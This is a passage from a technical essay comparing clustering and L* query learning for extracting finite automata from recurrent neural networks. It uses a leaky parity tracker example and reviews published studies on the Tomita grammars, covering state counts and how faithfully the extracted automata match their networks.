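If training stops while the network still has a separate hidden state for every string, extraction on longer strings keeps producing new states. All binary strings of up to 10 symbols give 2,047 states, and those of up to 15 give 65,535. Once some states have merged, parts of the automaton form loops while others still branch, so its size depends on which strings the researcher samples.

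Minimization can't make the missing mergers. Merrill and Tsilivis explain why using a prefix tree, a DFA that has one state for each prefix of a sample string and accepts only strings in the sample. Minimization preserves an automaton's language, so the minimized tree still accepts no new strings. To accept a longer string, the automaton needs a loop, and only a merger based on additional information, such as the closeness of two hidden vectors, can create one.

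Their own extraction method builds a prefix tree from a few hundred short strings and labels each state according to whether the network accepts or rejects. It then merges two states if their labels match and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is above a threshold, normally 0.99. Finally, it minimizes the automaton. If the mergers leave a transition missing, the automaton rejects every string that needs it. The network may classify all those strings correctly, in which case only the extracted automaton is wrong.

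Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. In the leaky tracker, all positive hidden values have the same direction, as do all negative values. Merging hidden states by cosine similarity would therefore return the two-state parity automaton from strings of up to 10 symbols, whereas the distance rule gives 21 states. The two-state automaton matches the target language, but only the 21-state one shows that the hidden state keeps changing with string length.

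### Training past full accuracy

Merrill and Tsilivis found in 2022 that extra training can make extraction easier. They trained tanh networks with 100 hidden units on the seven Tomita grammars, using 100,000 strings of length 100, and validated them on 1,000 strings of length 200. All networks reached 100% validation accuracy within one or two epochs. They then continued training and compared the automata they extracted at different stages.

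For grammar 6, the network had 100% validation accuracy after 2 epochs and after 20, but recovering the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20. Across grammars 1 to 6, the number of states after merging and before minimization tended to fall with further training, with some sudden temporary increases. With enough training, the minimized automata reached the correct size. Merrill and Tsilivis call this effect of continued training implicit merging.

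They counted an extraction as successful if the automaton agreed with the network on 1,000 strings of 0 to 50 symbols and, after minimization, was the same size as the target's minimal automaton. With 300 strings in the prefix tree, the method recovered the correct automaton for grammars 1 to 6 in every run. For grammar 7, it succeeded in three of five runs, with an average agreement of 99.62%. These scores measure fidelity only on strings of up to 50 symbols, half the training length, and the networks probably made almost no mistakes on strings that short.

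The networks could keep changing after reaching full accuracy because, as Howe also notes, the loss keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. This fits the account of van Rossem and Saxe, but Merrill and Tsilivis did not test that mechanism. They speculate that the mergers may come from saturation, in which growing weights push tanh outputs towards −1 or 1 and nearby hidden vectors end up at the same corner of the state space. Saturation cannot account for every merger, since van Rossem and Saxe also observed mergers in ReLU networks, whose positive values have no upper limit.

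Mali, Kifer and colleagues also report that longer training helps in *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023). They trained networks on the Tomita grammars with strings of up to 50 symbols and extracted automata by clustering. In one comparison, they stopped training once a network had kept 100% validation accuracy for five epochs in a row.

| Network | Stable extractions after longer training | After early stopping |
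|---|---|---|
| Second-order RNN | 8 of 10 | an automaton, but with far more states |
| LSTM | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Ordinary RNN | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The counts are weak evidence, because a change of two cases in ten could easily be due to chance. Mali and colleagues do not say what the ten cases were, although there are only seven Tomita grammars. They also do not fully define a stable extraction. Their only explicit rule is that an extraction is unstable if it does not finish within 1,500 seconds. Larger automata take longer to minimize, so the result depends partly on automaton size and computing speed, and a redundant automaton could fail even if it described the network perfectly.

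For the second-order networks that stopped early, minimization did not always produce the grammar's minimal DFA. Redundant states alone cannot explain the mismatch, because minimization would have removed them. The extracted automaton must have accepted a different language from the grammar's, either because the network did so or because clustering had introduced errors.

Unfinished mergers may not be the only cause of the difference between architectures. On test strings of up to 400 symbols, the LSTMs of Mali and colleagues averaged between 60% and 80% accuracy, depending on the grammar, while the second-order networks averaged at least 98.5% on every grammar. Some of the LSTMs' extra states may therefore have been truly different, in which case a faithful extraction would have had to keep them.

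## What clustering extracts from a network with drifting states

Clustering tends to drop the states that record how far a hidden state has decayed. As a result, the extracted automaton often recognizes the target language more accurately than the drifting network does, but it describes the network badly on long strings.

Clustering groups hidden states into regions, either equal cells or k-means clusters, and treats each region as an automaton state, labeled accepting or rejecting according to the network's readout. Drift can make the transitions between these regions ambiguous. Two hidden states in the same region may lie at different distances from its edge, so the same symbol can keep one inside and move the other out. The region then has two successors for that symbol, but a DFA allows only one, so the method has to choose between them.

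### The first-visit and majority rules

In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Giles, Miller and colleagues explored the cells outward from the initial hidden state, feeding the network each symbol in turn. If the next hidden state fell into a cell they had already found, they drew a transition to that cell and stopped following that path. Otherwise they added the new cell as a state and continued from there. The search follows each symbol out of a cell only once, so the first hidden state to enter a cell determines all its outgoing transitions, and conflicts with later hidden states in that cell go undetected. Giles and colleagues note that a different order of exploration can produce a different automaton.

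The majority rule of Wang and colleagues, which keeps only the most frequent successor, does encounter conflicts but discards the minority.

### The leaky tracker in eight cells

Suppose eight cells, each 0.25 wide, cover the range from −1 to 1. The leaky parity tracker starts at h = 1, in the top cell. A 0 takes h to 0.98, which is in the same cell, so under the first-visit rule this transition becomes a loop. A 1 takes h to −0.98, in the bottom cell, which becomes the second state. From −0.98, a 0 takes h to −0.9604, still in the bottom cell, and a 1 takes it to 0.9604, back in the top cell.

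Every transition now has a target, so the search ends. The top cell accepts and the bottom cell rejects, so the result is the exact two-state parity automaton. The search used only strings of at most two symbols, so it did not reveal that the network rejects every string longer than 113 symbols.

The majority rule can use longer strings. After 14 symbols the size of h is about 0.754, and after 15 it is about 0.739, so the fifteenth symbol is the first to take h out of the two outer cells. Until then a 0 has always led from the top cell back to itself. Now it leads to the cell below. A string of 200 symbols produces these transitions:

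| Size of h | Symbols read so far | Next h in the same size range | Next h in a smaller range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 14 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 15 to 34 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 35 to 68 | 33 | 1 |
| 0 to 0.25 | 69 to 199 | 131 | 0 |

If a researcher pools the transitions from many random strings, the majority rule discards about 3 in every 200, and the discarded transitions are the only evidence of the leak in the transition table. The transitions it keeps connect the top and bottom cells only to each other and to themselves. No path from the start state leads to the six inner cells, so minimization removes them and again returns the parity automaton.

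The innermost positive cell also has conflicting labels. The network accepts the hidden states it reaches there after 69 to 113 symbols and rejects those it reaches after 114 or more. The conflict doesn't affect the result because the automaton never enters that cell.

The majority rule is especially likely to miss slow drift. A hidden state that spends m steps in a region contributes m − 1 transitions that stay and one that leaves, so the rule picks staying whenever m is more than 2. Slower drift increases m, which makes the leaving transition a smaller share of the total. The rule would also miss the departure of a hidden state that lingers near a saddle before moving away.

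Describing the tracker on strings of every length takes 227 states, so the eight cells cannot do it, however their successors are chosen. The repaired tracker fits the cells perfectly and produces no conflict on strings of any length, because the size of its hidden state always lies between about 0.859 and 1, which keeps it in the outer cells. Clustering returns the same automaton for both trackers, although one of them fails after 113 symbols.

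### More cells, different automata

Doubling the number of cells to 16 leaves conflicts in the leaky tracker, and the first now occurs at the seventh symbol instead of the fifteenth. The first-visit rule still returns the parity automaton, as it does for any number of cells from 2 to 50.

Changing only the partition, to 1,000 cells, changes the extracted automaton. Each cell is 0.002 wide, and each symbol shrinks h by more than that as long as the size of h is above 0.1. Every string length up to the horizon therefore has its own pair of cells, and after minimization the first-visit rule returns the 227-state automaton, which agrees with the network on every string.

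Giles and colleagues saw a similar dependence in trained networks. A program generated a random language whose minimal automaton has ten states, and the researchers looked at it only after guessing it from their extractions. They trained four second-order networks, two with 6 hidden neurons and two with 10, on the first 1,000 strings in alphabetical order. Three of the four converged in under 1,000 epochs. The researchers divided each neuron's range into q equal intervals and obtained the same ten-state automaton from one 10-neuron network at q = 2 and from the 6-neuron network at q = 2, 3 and 4. The automata for other values of q all differed from one another and usually had more than 100 states.

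Of these automata, Giles and colleagues chose the one that had the fewest states and appeared most often across networks and partitions, and their guess was correct. This is a sensible way to find the language behind the training data, but it works against any automaton that records a network's decay. For the leaky tracker, it would select parity, which appears at 49 settings, over the 227-state automaton. Giles and colleagues do not report whether their large automata reproduced the networks' mistakes, so some may have been more faithful to the networks than the one they chose.

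In a 4-neuron network trained on Tomita grammar 4, the number of extracted states rose and then fell during training, much as van Rossem and Saxe later observed. Once the network had learned the grammar, the minimized automaton had four states for every q tested. This agreement suggests that the hidden states have formed separate groups, but it is not conclusive, because the leaky tracker also produces the same result over a wide range of partitions.

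### Automata that outperform their networks

Giles and colleagues tested the networks for the ten-state language on all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols. Every network made some mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the strings, while the extracted automaton made none. If the alphabetical order put shorter strings first, the training strings had at most nine symbols, and about 98% of the test strings were longer. The automaton's advantage did not surprise the researchers, because errors can accumulate in a network as it reads a long string.

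An automaton extracted from the tracker by the first-visit rule treats every visit to a cell like the first one. In effect, it resets h to 1 or −0.98 after each symbol, so the leak never builds up. The network has no such reset. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, likewise attribute declining accuracy on long strings to unstable internal representations of the automaton's states. They say the sigmoid function and the recurrence both contribute to this instability.

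The preprint by Wang and colleagues gives error counts for second-order networks at different stages of training, on 100,000 strings of length 200.

| Tomita grammar | Training epoch | Errors by the network | Errors by the extracted automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8,451 | 99,771 |
| 3 | 20 | 53 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | 1,037 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 34,390 | 49,762 |
| 4 | 10 | 28,179 | 0 |
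| 4 | 20 | 279 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 6 | 0 |

For grammar 4 at epoch 10, the automaton classified every string correctly but agreed with the network on only 71.8% of them, because the network misclassified the rest.

The test strings make the automata look somewhat better than they are. Wang and colleagues kept the natural proportion of accepted and rejected strings. Fewer than one in ten million random strings of length 200 avoids three 0s in a row, so the test for grammar 4 contains almost only strings that should be rejected, and an automaton that rejected everything would also pass. For a network, the test mainly measures whether it keeps rejecting after reading 000. An automaton always does, because its dead state loops on every symbol.

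This also explains how an incorrect automaton can outperform its network on long strings. Wang and colleagues trained networks with only 9 hidden neurons on grammars 3 and 4 until they were 100% accurate on short test strings. The automata they extracted were incorrect, with accuracies of 93% and 98% on the same strings. On longer strings, from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors as length increased, while the automata made fewer. Wang and colleagues point out that rejected strings make up a larger share of all strings as length increases, and that the incorrect automata reject many of the same strings as the correct ones.

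### When the automata were inconsistent

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained ten second-order networks per grammar, each from a different random initial hidden state, on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. They extracted 13 automata from each network, one for each number of clusters K from 3 to 15, and counted an extraction as a success if the automaton was 100% accurate on the short test strings. All 130 extractions succeeded for grammar 1 but only half did for grammar 3, and the average success rate over the seven grammars was 75%.

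Most of the inconsistency occurred with few clusters. Below 8 clusters, the automata for every grammar except 1 and 2 were inaccurate on average and varied widely. Grammar 3, for example, needs five states, so its 20 extractions with 3 or 4 clusters could not have succeeded. With enough clusters, the ten networks gave nearly the same results, so the random starting point mattered little.

Wang and colleagues explain how too few clusters produce conflicting transitions. If k-means puts two automaton states into one cluster, and the same symbol leads from them to two different states, the cluster has two successors for that symbol, although each hidden state in the network has only one. More clusters can separate the two states and remove this conflict, but they can remove conflicts caused by drift only if the clusters become so small that a single step moves the hidden state out of its cluster,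 as with the tracker's 1,000 cells. A researcher who raises K and still finds two successors for one symbol has some reason to suspect drift.

Network size also mattered. For grammar 3, extraction failed at every K with 5 hidden neurons and succeeded over a much wider range of K with more than 10.

Even successful automata could differ from the target. Those the paper shows for grammars 3, 4 and 7 have one or two more states than the true automata. The extra states make the extracted automata reject strings of fewer than three symbols, which never appeared in the data, so no test on strings of 3 to 15 symbols could reveal the difference.

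A companion study, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), extended the comparison to other architectures. It again used ten random starts and 3 to 15 clusters, and trained every network to 100% accuracy on its training strings. For grammars 5 and 6, second-order networks and MI-RNNs, both of which multiply hidden values by input values, yielded correct automata, but LSTMs, GRUs and ordinary recurrent networks yielded none. For grammar 2, automata from the ordinary networks averaged almost 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of them were fully correct, so a high average can hide many small mistakes in the transitions.

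The researchers suggest that the hidden states of LSTMs and GRUs may not be spatially separate, and that the gates may distinguish states that k-means cannot. An LSTM can also have the same hidden vector at two time steps but different memory-cell values, which can lead to different next states. Clustering only the hidden vectors can then produce conflicting transitions even without drift, so failed clustering doesn't show that these networks lacked stable states.

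### A rule recovered or a rule supplied

One interpretation of the results is that clustering removes noise from a rule the network has learned. Das and Mozer built this idea into a network called DOLCE, which clusters its hidden states during training. They assume that the task requires a finite set of states and that the network's actual state is a noisy version of one of them because its weights are inaccurate. If this is right, the discarded transitions are errors, and an automaton without them is closer to what the network learned.

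The ten-state language supports this view. There are trillions of ten-state automata over two symbols, and a partition into equal cells doesn't indicate which one generated the training strings. When networks of different sizes yield the same correct automaton, the distinctions between its states must come from the networks. In *Heuristics for the Extraction of Rules from Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin, Giles and Miller also report a correlation between how well networks generalize and the rules extracted from them.

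Grammars 5 and 6 provide a control. In the published version of their study, Wang and colleagues report scores on strings of length 200, where 1.0 is perfect. Until the networks learned these grammars, the extracted automata scored 0.67 on grammar 5 and 0.5 on grammar 6. These appear to be F1 scores, which combine missed and false acceptances. If so, an automaton that accepted every string would score the same, since half of all long strings of even length belong to grammar 5 and about a third to grammar 6. Clustering had evidently found no useful states, since it can't supply a distinction that the hidden states lack. Once the networks had learned to count, both they and the automata scored 1.0.

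But a partition can make a temporary distinction permanent, and the leaky tracker does not follow the resulting rule. Its two-state automaton correctly describes the network's transitions on strings of one or two symbols, but the automaton's loops extend those transitions to strings of every length, which the network does not do. The network never returns to h = 1 or −1, and its later answers depend on how far h has moved from those values, so the leak is not noise around them. In DOLCE, the clustering is part of the network itself, so the network can benefit from the correction.

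On short strings, then, the noise interpretation is usually better, since the transitions reflect differences that the network really makes. For strings longer than those used in the extraction, the automaton is a prediction that needs separate evidence, and the discarded transitions provide some. If these were random errors, they should occur at all positions in a string, and the hidden state should often return to its usual region. In the leaky tracker, every exception from the outer cells occurs at the fifteenth symbol, and the hidden state never returns.

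In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen objected that the extracted machine depends on how the observer partitions the state space, because nearby hidden states can later diverge. In his three-neuron example, a thousand hidden states within 0.01 of a common point fell on both sides of the output boundary after 17 steps and had spread across the state space after 50. Such a network eventually separates states that share a region, however small the region is. The reply is that attractors pull nearby states together, so their basins exist whatever partition the observer chooses. The networks in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* often stayed accurate on long strings and plausibly have such attractors. This reply supports extracting an automaton from the repaired tracker but not from the leaky one, where partitions of 50 and 1,000 cells give different languages.

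Wang and colleagues trained networks from ten random initial hidden states and found that the networks yield similar automata when K is large enough. They present this as an answer to Kolen, but the experiment doesn't measure whether two nearby hidden states in one trained network stay close on a long string.

Kolen accepted that none of this matters to an engineer who wants a finite automaton and then discards the network. *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a use that requires keeping both. When the true automaton is unknown, the extracted one is used in its place to check the network's answers on slightly altered strings. A reset that removes drift helps here, provided that the automaton has the right states, because it exposes the network's errors.

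The same paper also suggests analyzing a high-fidelity automaton in place of the network, which is harder to study. The two-state automaton would be a poor substitute for the leaky tracker, because its fidelity is perfect up to the horizon but only about 78% on random strings with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 200.

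## What query learning extracts from a network with a length limit

Clustering returns the two-state parity automaton from the leaky tracker because it discards the transitions that record the leak. Query learning has no such step. L* gives two strings separate states when it finds a continuation after which the network classifies them differently, so its target is the network's language, including the errors. The exact automaton for the leaky tracker has 227 states, but L* can get beyond two only if the teacher supplies a string of at least 114 symbols.

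### How a disagreement becomes a state

L* starts with one row, for the empty string, and one column, for the empty continuation. The leaky tracker accepts the empty string and 0 but rejects 1, so L* adds a second state for 1. The tracker rejects 10 and accepts 11, which fills in the remaining transitions. After these five membership queries, L* proposes the parity automaton.

Suppose the teacher now returns a run of 114 0s, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. The automaton puts the empty string and 0 in the same state, but the network accepts a continuation of 113 0s after the empty string and rejects it after 0. This continuation becomes a new column, which splits the even state in two. The new automaton still accepts the run of 114 0s, so the same string is the next counterexample. The next column is a run of 112 0s, which separates 0 from 00.

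For the leaky tracker, each new column splits exactly one state, so getting from 2 states to 227 takes 225 counterexamples. The finished table has 455 rows and 226 columns, or about 103,000 entries, which take little computation to fill for a network this small.

Weiss and colleagues note that every counterexample is a real disagreement between the automaton and the network, so a concrete input justifies every state. L* also proposes only minimal automata, which rules out redundant states. A large automaton from L* therefore reflects the network's behavior, whereas when extraction uses clustering, a bad partition can add complexity that survives minimization.

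### Why the exact answer has 2N + 1 states

Take a network that accepts even-parity strings of up to N symbols and rejects all others. Counting the Myhill-Nerode classes by string length gives the size of its minimal automaton:

- The empty string has one state.
- Each length from 1 to N − 1 has two states, one for each parity, which makes 2(N − 1).
- The even-parity strings of length N share one state. The network accepts them but none of their extensions.
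- The odd-parity strings of length N and all longer strings share a dead state.

The total is 1 + 2(N − 1) + 1 + 1 = 2N + 1.

No two of these states can merge. After a live string of ℓ symbols, the longest continuation that the network accepts has N − ℓ symbols, so strings of different lengths need different states. If two strings have the same length but different parity, the network accepts one and rejects the other, so they also need different states. With N = 113, there are 227 states.

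As the network gets closer to true parity, its minimal automaton grows further beyond the two states that parity needs. With a leak factor of 0.99, the horizon is 229 and the minimal automaton has 459 states. With a leak factor of 0.999, it has 4,603 states. The shortest string that could distinguish the network from true parity also gets longer.

### Short searches stop at two states

The leaky tracker matches parity on strings of up to 113 symbols, so a teacher that searches only those strings will accept the first automaton L* produces.

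The method of Weiss and colleagues would do that. In the extended version of their paper, the teacher for small regular languages tries 100 random strings of 0 to 10 symbols before it accepts an automaton, but none of these is long enough. The other part of the search compares the proposed automaton with a partition of the hidden states, which starts as a single region. In the leaky tracker, the hidden values for the empty string and for 1 both lie in that region, although the automaton puts the two strings in different states. The network's outputs confirm that the strings differ, so the method splits the region somewhere between −0.98 and 0.98. It then follows each symbol out of each region once, as the first-visit rule does in clustering, and finds no further conflict after examining strings of at most two symbols.

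Query learning and clustering thus return the same automaton, for much the same reason. If the teacher instead drew strings with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 200, about one in five would be a counterexample, with the learner and network unchanged.

Short counterexamples have practical advantages. L* takes about m queries to analyze a counterexample of m symbols (*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, 2021), so analyzing very long ones can take up most of the running time. Weiss and colleagues found that long counterexamples often made the automaton much larger without helping it generalize, so their method returns the shortest one available. But if the network has a length limit, the much larger automaton is the correct one.

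Weiss and colleagues' experiments on trained networks show the same dependence on the search. They extracted automata from 180 networks trained on random languages with five or ten states, and no counterexample had more than 20 symbols. When they removed the random strings and the finer initial partition, most extractions stopped at automata with about two states, which agreed with their networks on only 54% to 74% of random strings. They explain that at this early stage the automaton and the partition both reflect only very short strings and have not yet diverged.

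The safeguards did not always help. In the 2018 experiments, the method recovered the target language from 36 of 54 networks. Weiss and colleagues report that for one LSTM it stopped at two states, although the target had five. The three automata in that group agreed with their networks on an average of 93% of strings of length 10. If the other two agreed on every string, the two-state automaton agreed on about 79%. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a finer partition when random samples show that the method has accepted too simple an automaton.

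Longer random strings would not fully solve the problem either, because they would almost never include a 1 followed by a hundred 0s, the string on which the tracker with a drift of 0.01 fails. A teacher would have to try long runs of one symbol to find it quickly.

### Automata that never stop growing

Unlike the leaky tracker, the tracker with a drift of 0.01 has no finite automaton that matches it exactly, if it runs in exact arithmetic. After m 0s, its hidden value is 1 + 0.01m. A 1 then makes the value negative, and it takes another m + 100 0s to bring it back above 0. The continuation "1, then m + 100 0s" therefore leads to acceptance after m 0s but not after m + 1. Every value of m needs its own state, so by the Myhill-Nerode criterion the tracker's language is not regular, and there is always another counterexample however many states L* has found.

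Weiss and colleagues observed this kind of growth in a GRU and an LSTM trained on balanced parentheses, a language that is not regular because the nesting can be arbitrarily deep. The training strings had up to 11 levels of nesting. At first, L* produced automata that handled nesting to a fixed depth, and each counterexample raised the depth by one. In 400 seconds, the automata reached depth 8 for both networks. The partition search then found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepts, and the next automaton no longer matched balanced parentheses to any depth. When random strings replaced the partition search, the automata reached only depths 2 and 3.

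### Early errors in networks with perfect test scores

Most of the misclassified strings that Weiss and colleagues reported in 2018 were short. They trained one LSTM on a language in which the digits 1 to 5 must appear in order, with letters scattered among them. It scored 100% on 20,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. L* proposed the correct automaton for the target language after 9.5 seconds, and an extraction that stopped there would have seemed successful. After another 85 seconds, the partition search found aca11, which the network accepts although it contains no 2, 3, 4 or 5.

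| Network | Longest training string | A short misclassified string | Last automaton within 400 seconds | Agreement with the network on training strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, digits in order | 43 | aca11 | 118 states | 100% |
| GRU, simple lists | 74 | [[,] | 441 states | 100% |
| LSTM, email addresses | 34 | 25.net | 134 states | close to chance |

All three networks had perfect test scores, but their horizons were at most five symbols. Their errors also differ from those caused by a leak. They occur on particular short strings, well within the training lengths, and nothing suggests that the hidden state had decayed by then. A search that starts with short strings and moves to longer ones is good at finding such errors but bad at finding a sudden failure at symbol 114.

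The first two automata are large but match their networks closely. On random strings of every length tested, the 118-state automaton agreed with its network more than 99.9% of the time, and the 441-state automaton always did. Query learning failed on the email network, and clustering did no better. With up to 100 clusters, k-means returned a one-state automaton that rejects every string.

### What extra time adds

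L* often runs out of time on imperfect networks, so the size of the extracted automaton depends on the time limit. Weiss and colleagues measured this effect on 40 networks trained on languages with ten states and ten symbols. Their training procedure was not good enough for these languages, so the networks reached only 74% to 79% test accuracy.

| Network | States after 50 seconds | States after 1,000 seconds | Agreement after 50 seconds | Agreement after 1,000 seconds |
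|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units | 116 | 810 | 85% | 90% |
| LSTM, 100 units | 113 | 728 | 77% | 82% |
| GRU, 50 units | 132 | 830 | 86% | 89% |
| GRU, 100 units | 141 | 780 | 76% | 81% |

*Averages over ten networks. Agreement is between the automaton and the network on random strings of length 1,000.*

Giving extraction twenty times as much time produced five to seven times as many states but raised agreement by only three to five percentage points. Most of the time went into filling the table after each counterexample. Equivalence queries took less than 1.5 seconds on average, and even the longest runs used fewer than ten counterexamples on average. A state count such as 800 therefore depends on the time limit as well as the network, and counts from studies with different limits are not comparable.

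### One very large automaton in the DeepDFA comparison

In *DeepDFA*, Umili and Capobianco (2024) propose a network that gradually turns into a DFA during training, with L* extraction as one of the baselines. For that baseline, they trained LSTMs and GRUs on strings of up to 30 symbols, chose the network that did best at length 60, and tested the extracted automaton at length 90. On the Tomita grammars, L* found automata of the correct size for all but grammar 6, where the automata averaged 170.6 states over five runs (standard deviation 374.7) instead of the three needed.

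Umili and Capobianco conclude that L* tends to overestimate the number of states, possibly because of overfitting. For grammar 6, however, L* most likely succeeded four times and one extraction went badly wrong. Four automata with 3 states and one with 841 would have exactly the reported average number of states and almost exactly the reported standard deviation. The reported accuracy of 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points, also fits four perfect automata and one at about 55%.

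The excess was more consistent on larger random languages. For targets with 20 states and three symbols, the L* automata averaged 390 states and 69.5% accuracy, even though the averages cover only the best five of ten runs. Accuracy here means agreement with the target, so if the networks had not learned these languages, a faithful automaton would also be large and inaccurate. The published scores are consistent with either that or a failure of L*.

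### Networks stopped at 85% accuracy

Dave and colleagues set out to compare the two families on networks that had clearly not finished learning. Their study, presented at a 2024 ICLR workshop, covers LSTMs, GRUs, second-order networks and MIRNNs. For each Tomita grammar, they used five hidden sizes, from one to five times the number of states in the minimal DFA, and ten random seeds. They trained one set of networks normally and another only partially, stopping once validation accuracy passed 85%. No network in the partially trained set exceeded 90%.

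Dave and colleagues extracted automata from every network with L*, following Weiss and colleagues, and with two clustering methods, k-means and self-organizing maps. When the networks had trained normally, L* and clustering gave similarly accurate automata. When the networks were only partially trained, L* failed to produce a valid automaton from LSTMs and GRUs for grammars 3 and 7, and its results varied widely for grammars 5 and 6. Clustering gave more consistent results, especially with second-order networks. They conclude that clustering is more stable and performs better when a network cannot reach 100% accuracy.

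According to the abstract, L* also produced more than 100 states for grammars 5 and 6 in partially trained networks, while clustering stayed close to the true numbers, 4 and 3. However, the paper plots state counts for the Tomita grammars only in its discussion of normally trained networks. For grammar 5, the largest L* automaton across ten seeds had more than 200 states for three of the four architectures and about 150 for the fourth. Clustering gave fewer than 10 states for most seeds. Because the L* figures are maxima, they give little information about a typical extraction.

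Normal training did not guarantee a good network either. For grammar 6, the standard deviation of test accuracy across seeds was 16 percentage points for the LSTMs, 24 for the GRUs and 26 for the MIRNNs, so some of these networks must have been far from perfect.

The paper also gives inconsistent totals. The abstract reports 3,600 networks and 18,000 automata from clustering, but the methods section reports 3,200 and 16,000. The difference comes from the number of Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several types. Four architectures, five sizes and ten seeds make 200 networks per language. Seven Tomita grammars, each with normal and partial training, and four Dyck languages give 3,600 networks. The section on computing requirements mentions only two Dyck languages, which gives 3,200. The Tomita results do not depend on which total is right.

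### Does clustering deserve the verdict?

Three choices in the study favor clustering, whatever the networks do.

First, clustering cannot return more states than it has clusters. Its state counts are low and steady partly because the researchers chose the number of clusters, whereas L* has no such cap.

L* was also run only once per network. For the clustering method, Dave and colleagues extracted five automata from each network with increasing numbers of clusters, minimized them, and kept the one that did best on the validation set. The labels in that set come from the target language, so this step picks the automaton closest to the target. It also tends to reduce the variation between seeds.

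The scoring matters most because the test labels also come from the target, not from the network. Stability means a small standard deviation of accuracy across seeds, so a program that ignored the network and always printed the correct automaton for the grammar would score 100% with a deviation of zero. A faithful automaton has to be wrong on the same test strings as the network. If a network is right on 88% of the strings and its automaton on 98%, the two disagree on at least 10% and at most 14%, so the automaton's higher accuracy shows that it does not match the network.

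These objections limit the study's conclusion, although they do not explain away the failures of L* on grammars 3 and 7. The study is good evidence that clustering can recover the target language from a network that is still learning it, which is useful to someone who wants the rule behind the training data. But Dave and colleagues do not report how often the automata agree with the networks, so the study is not evidence that clustering describes such a network better than L* does.

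The partially trained networks also differ from the leaky tracker in that they make mistakes on 10% to 15% of strings of the training lengths. The leaky tracker scores perfectly on the study's validation and test sets, so it would count as fully trained. If any networks in the study had a length limit like the leaky tracker's, they were in the normally trained group.

A count of 200 states could be correct for such a network, so an automaton's size alone does not show that L* was wrong. Grammar 5 requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. A string's length determines whether the two parities match, so only two of the four automaton states are possible at each length. For an even limit N, the count is again 2N + 1, so a network that followed grammar 5 up to 100 symbols and then rejected everything would need 201 states. The study does not show that its largest automata arose this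 way, and scattered errors are at least as likely a cause.

### Both methods on the same networks

In their extended paper, Weiss and colleagues made the comparison that Dave and colleagues left out. They ran L* and k-means on the same 180 networks and scored each automaton on how well it agreed with its network. For k-means, they tried seven values of k, from 1 to 31, and kept the automaton that agreed best with the network on the test set, so the selection here favored fidelity.

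| Networks | Test accuracy of the networks | States from L* | Agreement, L* | States from k-means | Agreement, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 50 units, ten-state targets | 91% | 67.8 | 88% | 6.4 | 67% |
| GRU, 50 units, ten-state targets | 94% | 76.2 | 92% | 12.4 | 83% |
| LSTM, 100 units, ten-state targets | 99% | 23.4 | 99% | 12.0 | 74% |
| LSTM, 100 units, five-state targets | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 3.9 | 81% |
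| GRU, 100 units, five-state targets | 100% | 5.0 | 100% | 4.9 | 100% |

*Averages over ten networks per row, for languages with three symbols. Agreement is between the automaton and the network on random strings of length 1,000.*

On the imperfect networks in the first two rows, L* returned automata that were six to eleven times as large as those from k-means but agreed with the networks more often. The 6.4-state k-means automata for the LSTMs disagree with the networks on a third of all strings. By the standards of Dave and colleagues, the k-means automata would still look better behaved, because their sizes are close to the true ten states.

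The cap of 31 clusters seems to be only part of the explanation. In the 40 networks with 74% to 79% accuracy, the partitions used to find counterexamples had about 1,030 regions each. The automata built directly from these partitions had 157 to 522 states after minimization, yet they agreed with the networks on only 61% to 70% of strings, compared with 76% to 90% for L*. This test is slightly unfair to clustering because the method refines its partition only as far as needed to find counterexamples.

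Clustering also did badly on LSTMs that had learned their languages perfectly, as the fourth row shows. Weiss and colleagues find this curious but don't explain it. Leaving out the LSTM's memory cell can't be the cause, because they clustered it together with the hidden vector. So part of the advantage of L* in the first row may come from a general weakness of k-means on LSTMs. The GRU rows are a cleaner comparison, with a gap of 9 points on imperfect networks. The results also come from the inventors of one of the two methods.

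However, *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) supports them. It compares L* with k-means (5, 10 and 15 clusters) and equal-interval partitions. L* did clearly better on running time, exact recovery of the grammar and accuracy on new strings.

Nobody appears to have since repeated Dave and colleagues' experiment on partially trained networks. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) compares a new algorithm with existing extraction on the Tomita grammars, but its main aim is to handle very large or infinite alphabets.

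A newer clustering method removes the fixed cap on the number of states. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) links hidden states within a distance ε of each other and treats each connected group as one state. It then merges groups where a symbol has several successors. If this leads to an inconsistency, the method halves ε and starts again, so the number of states depends on what consistency requires.

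On the leaky tracker, this rule would give either of the two answers, depending on the length of the sample strings, provided that a group containing both accepted and rejected hidden states counts as inconsistent. With strings of up to 113 symbols, the positive and negative hidden values form two consistent groups, and the result is the parity automaton. With strings of up to 200 symbols, the positive group contains values on both sides of the acceptance threshold, so the method has to halve ε until it is smaller than the last step across the threshold, which is about 0.002. With ε that small, every length up to the horizon has its own pair of groups, and minimization gives 227 states.

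## Finding the cause of a failed extraction

An automaton with 201 states for Tomita grammar 5 may be an exact description of a network that stops working after 100 symbols. It may also be whatever L* had built from a few scattered errors when its time ran out. Telling these cases apart takes further tests on the network. A bad automaton usually has one or more of five causes:

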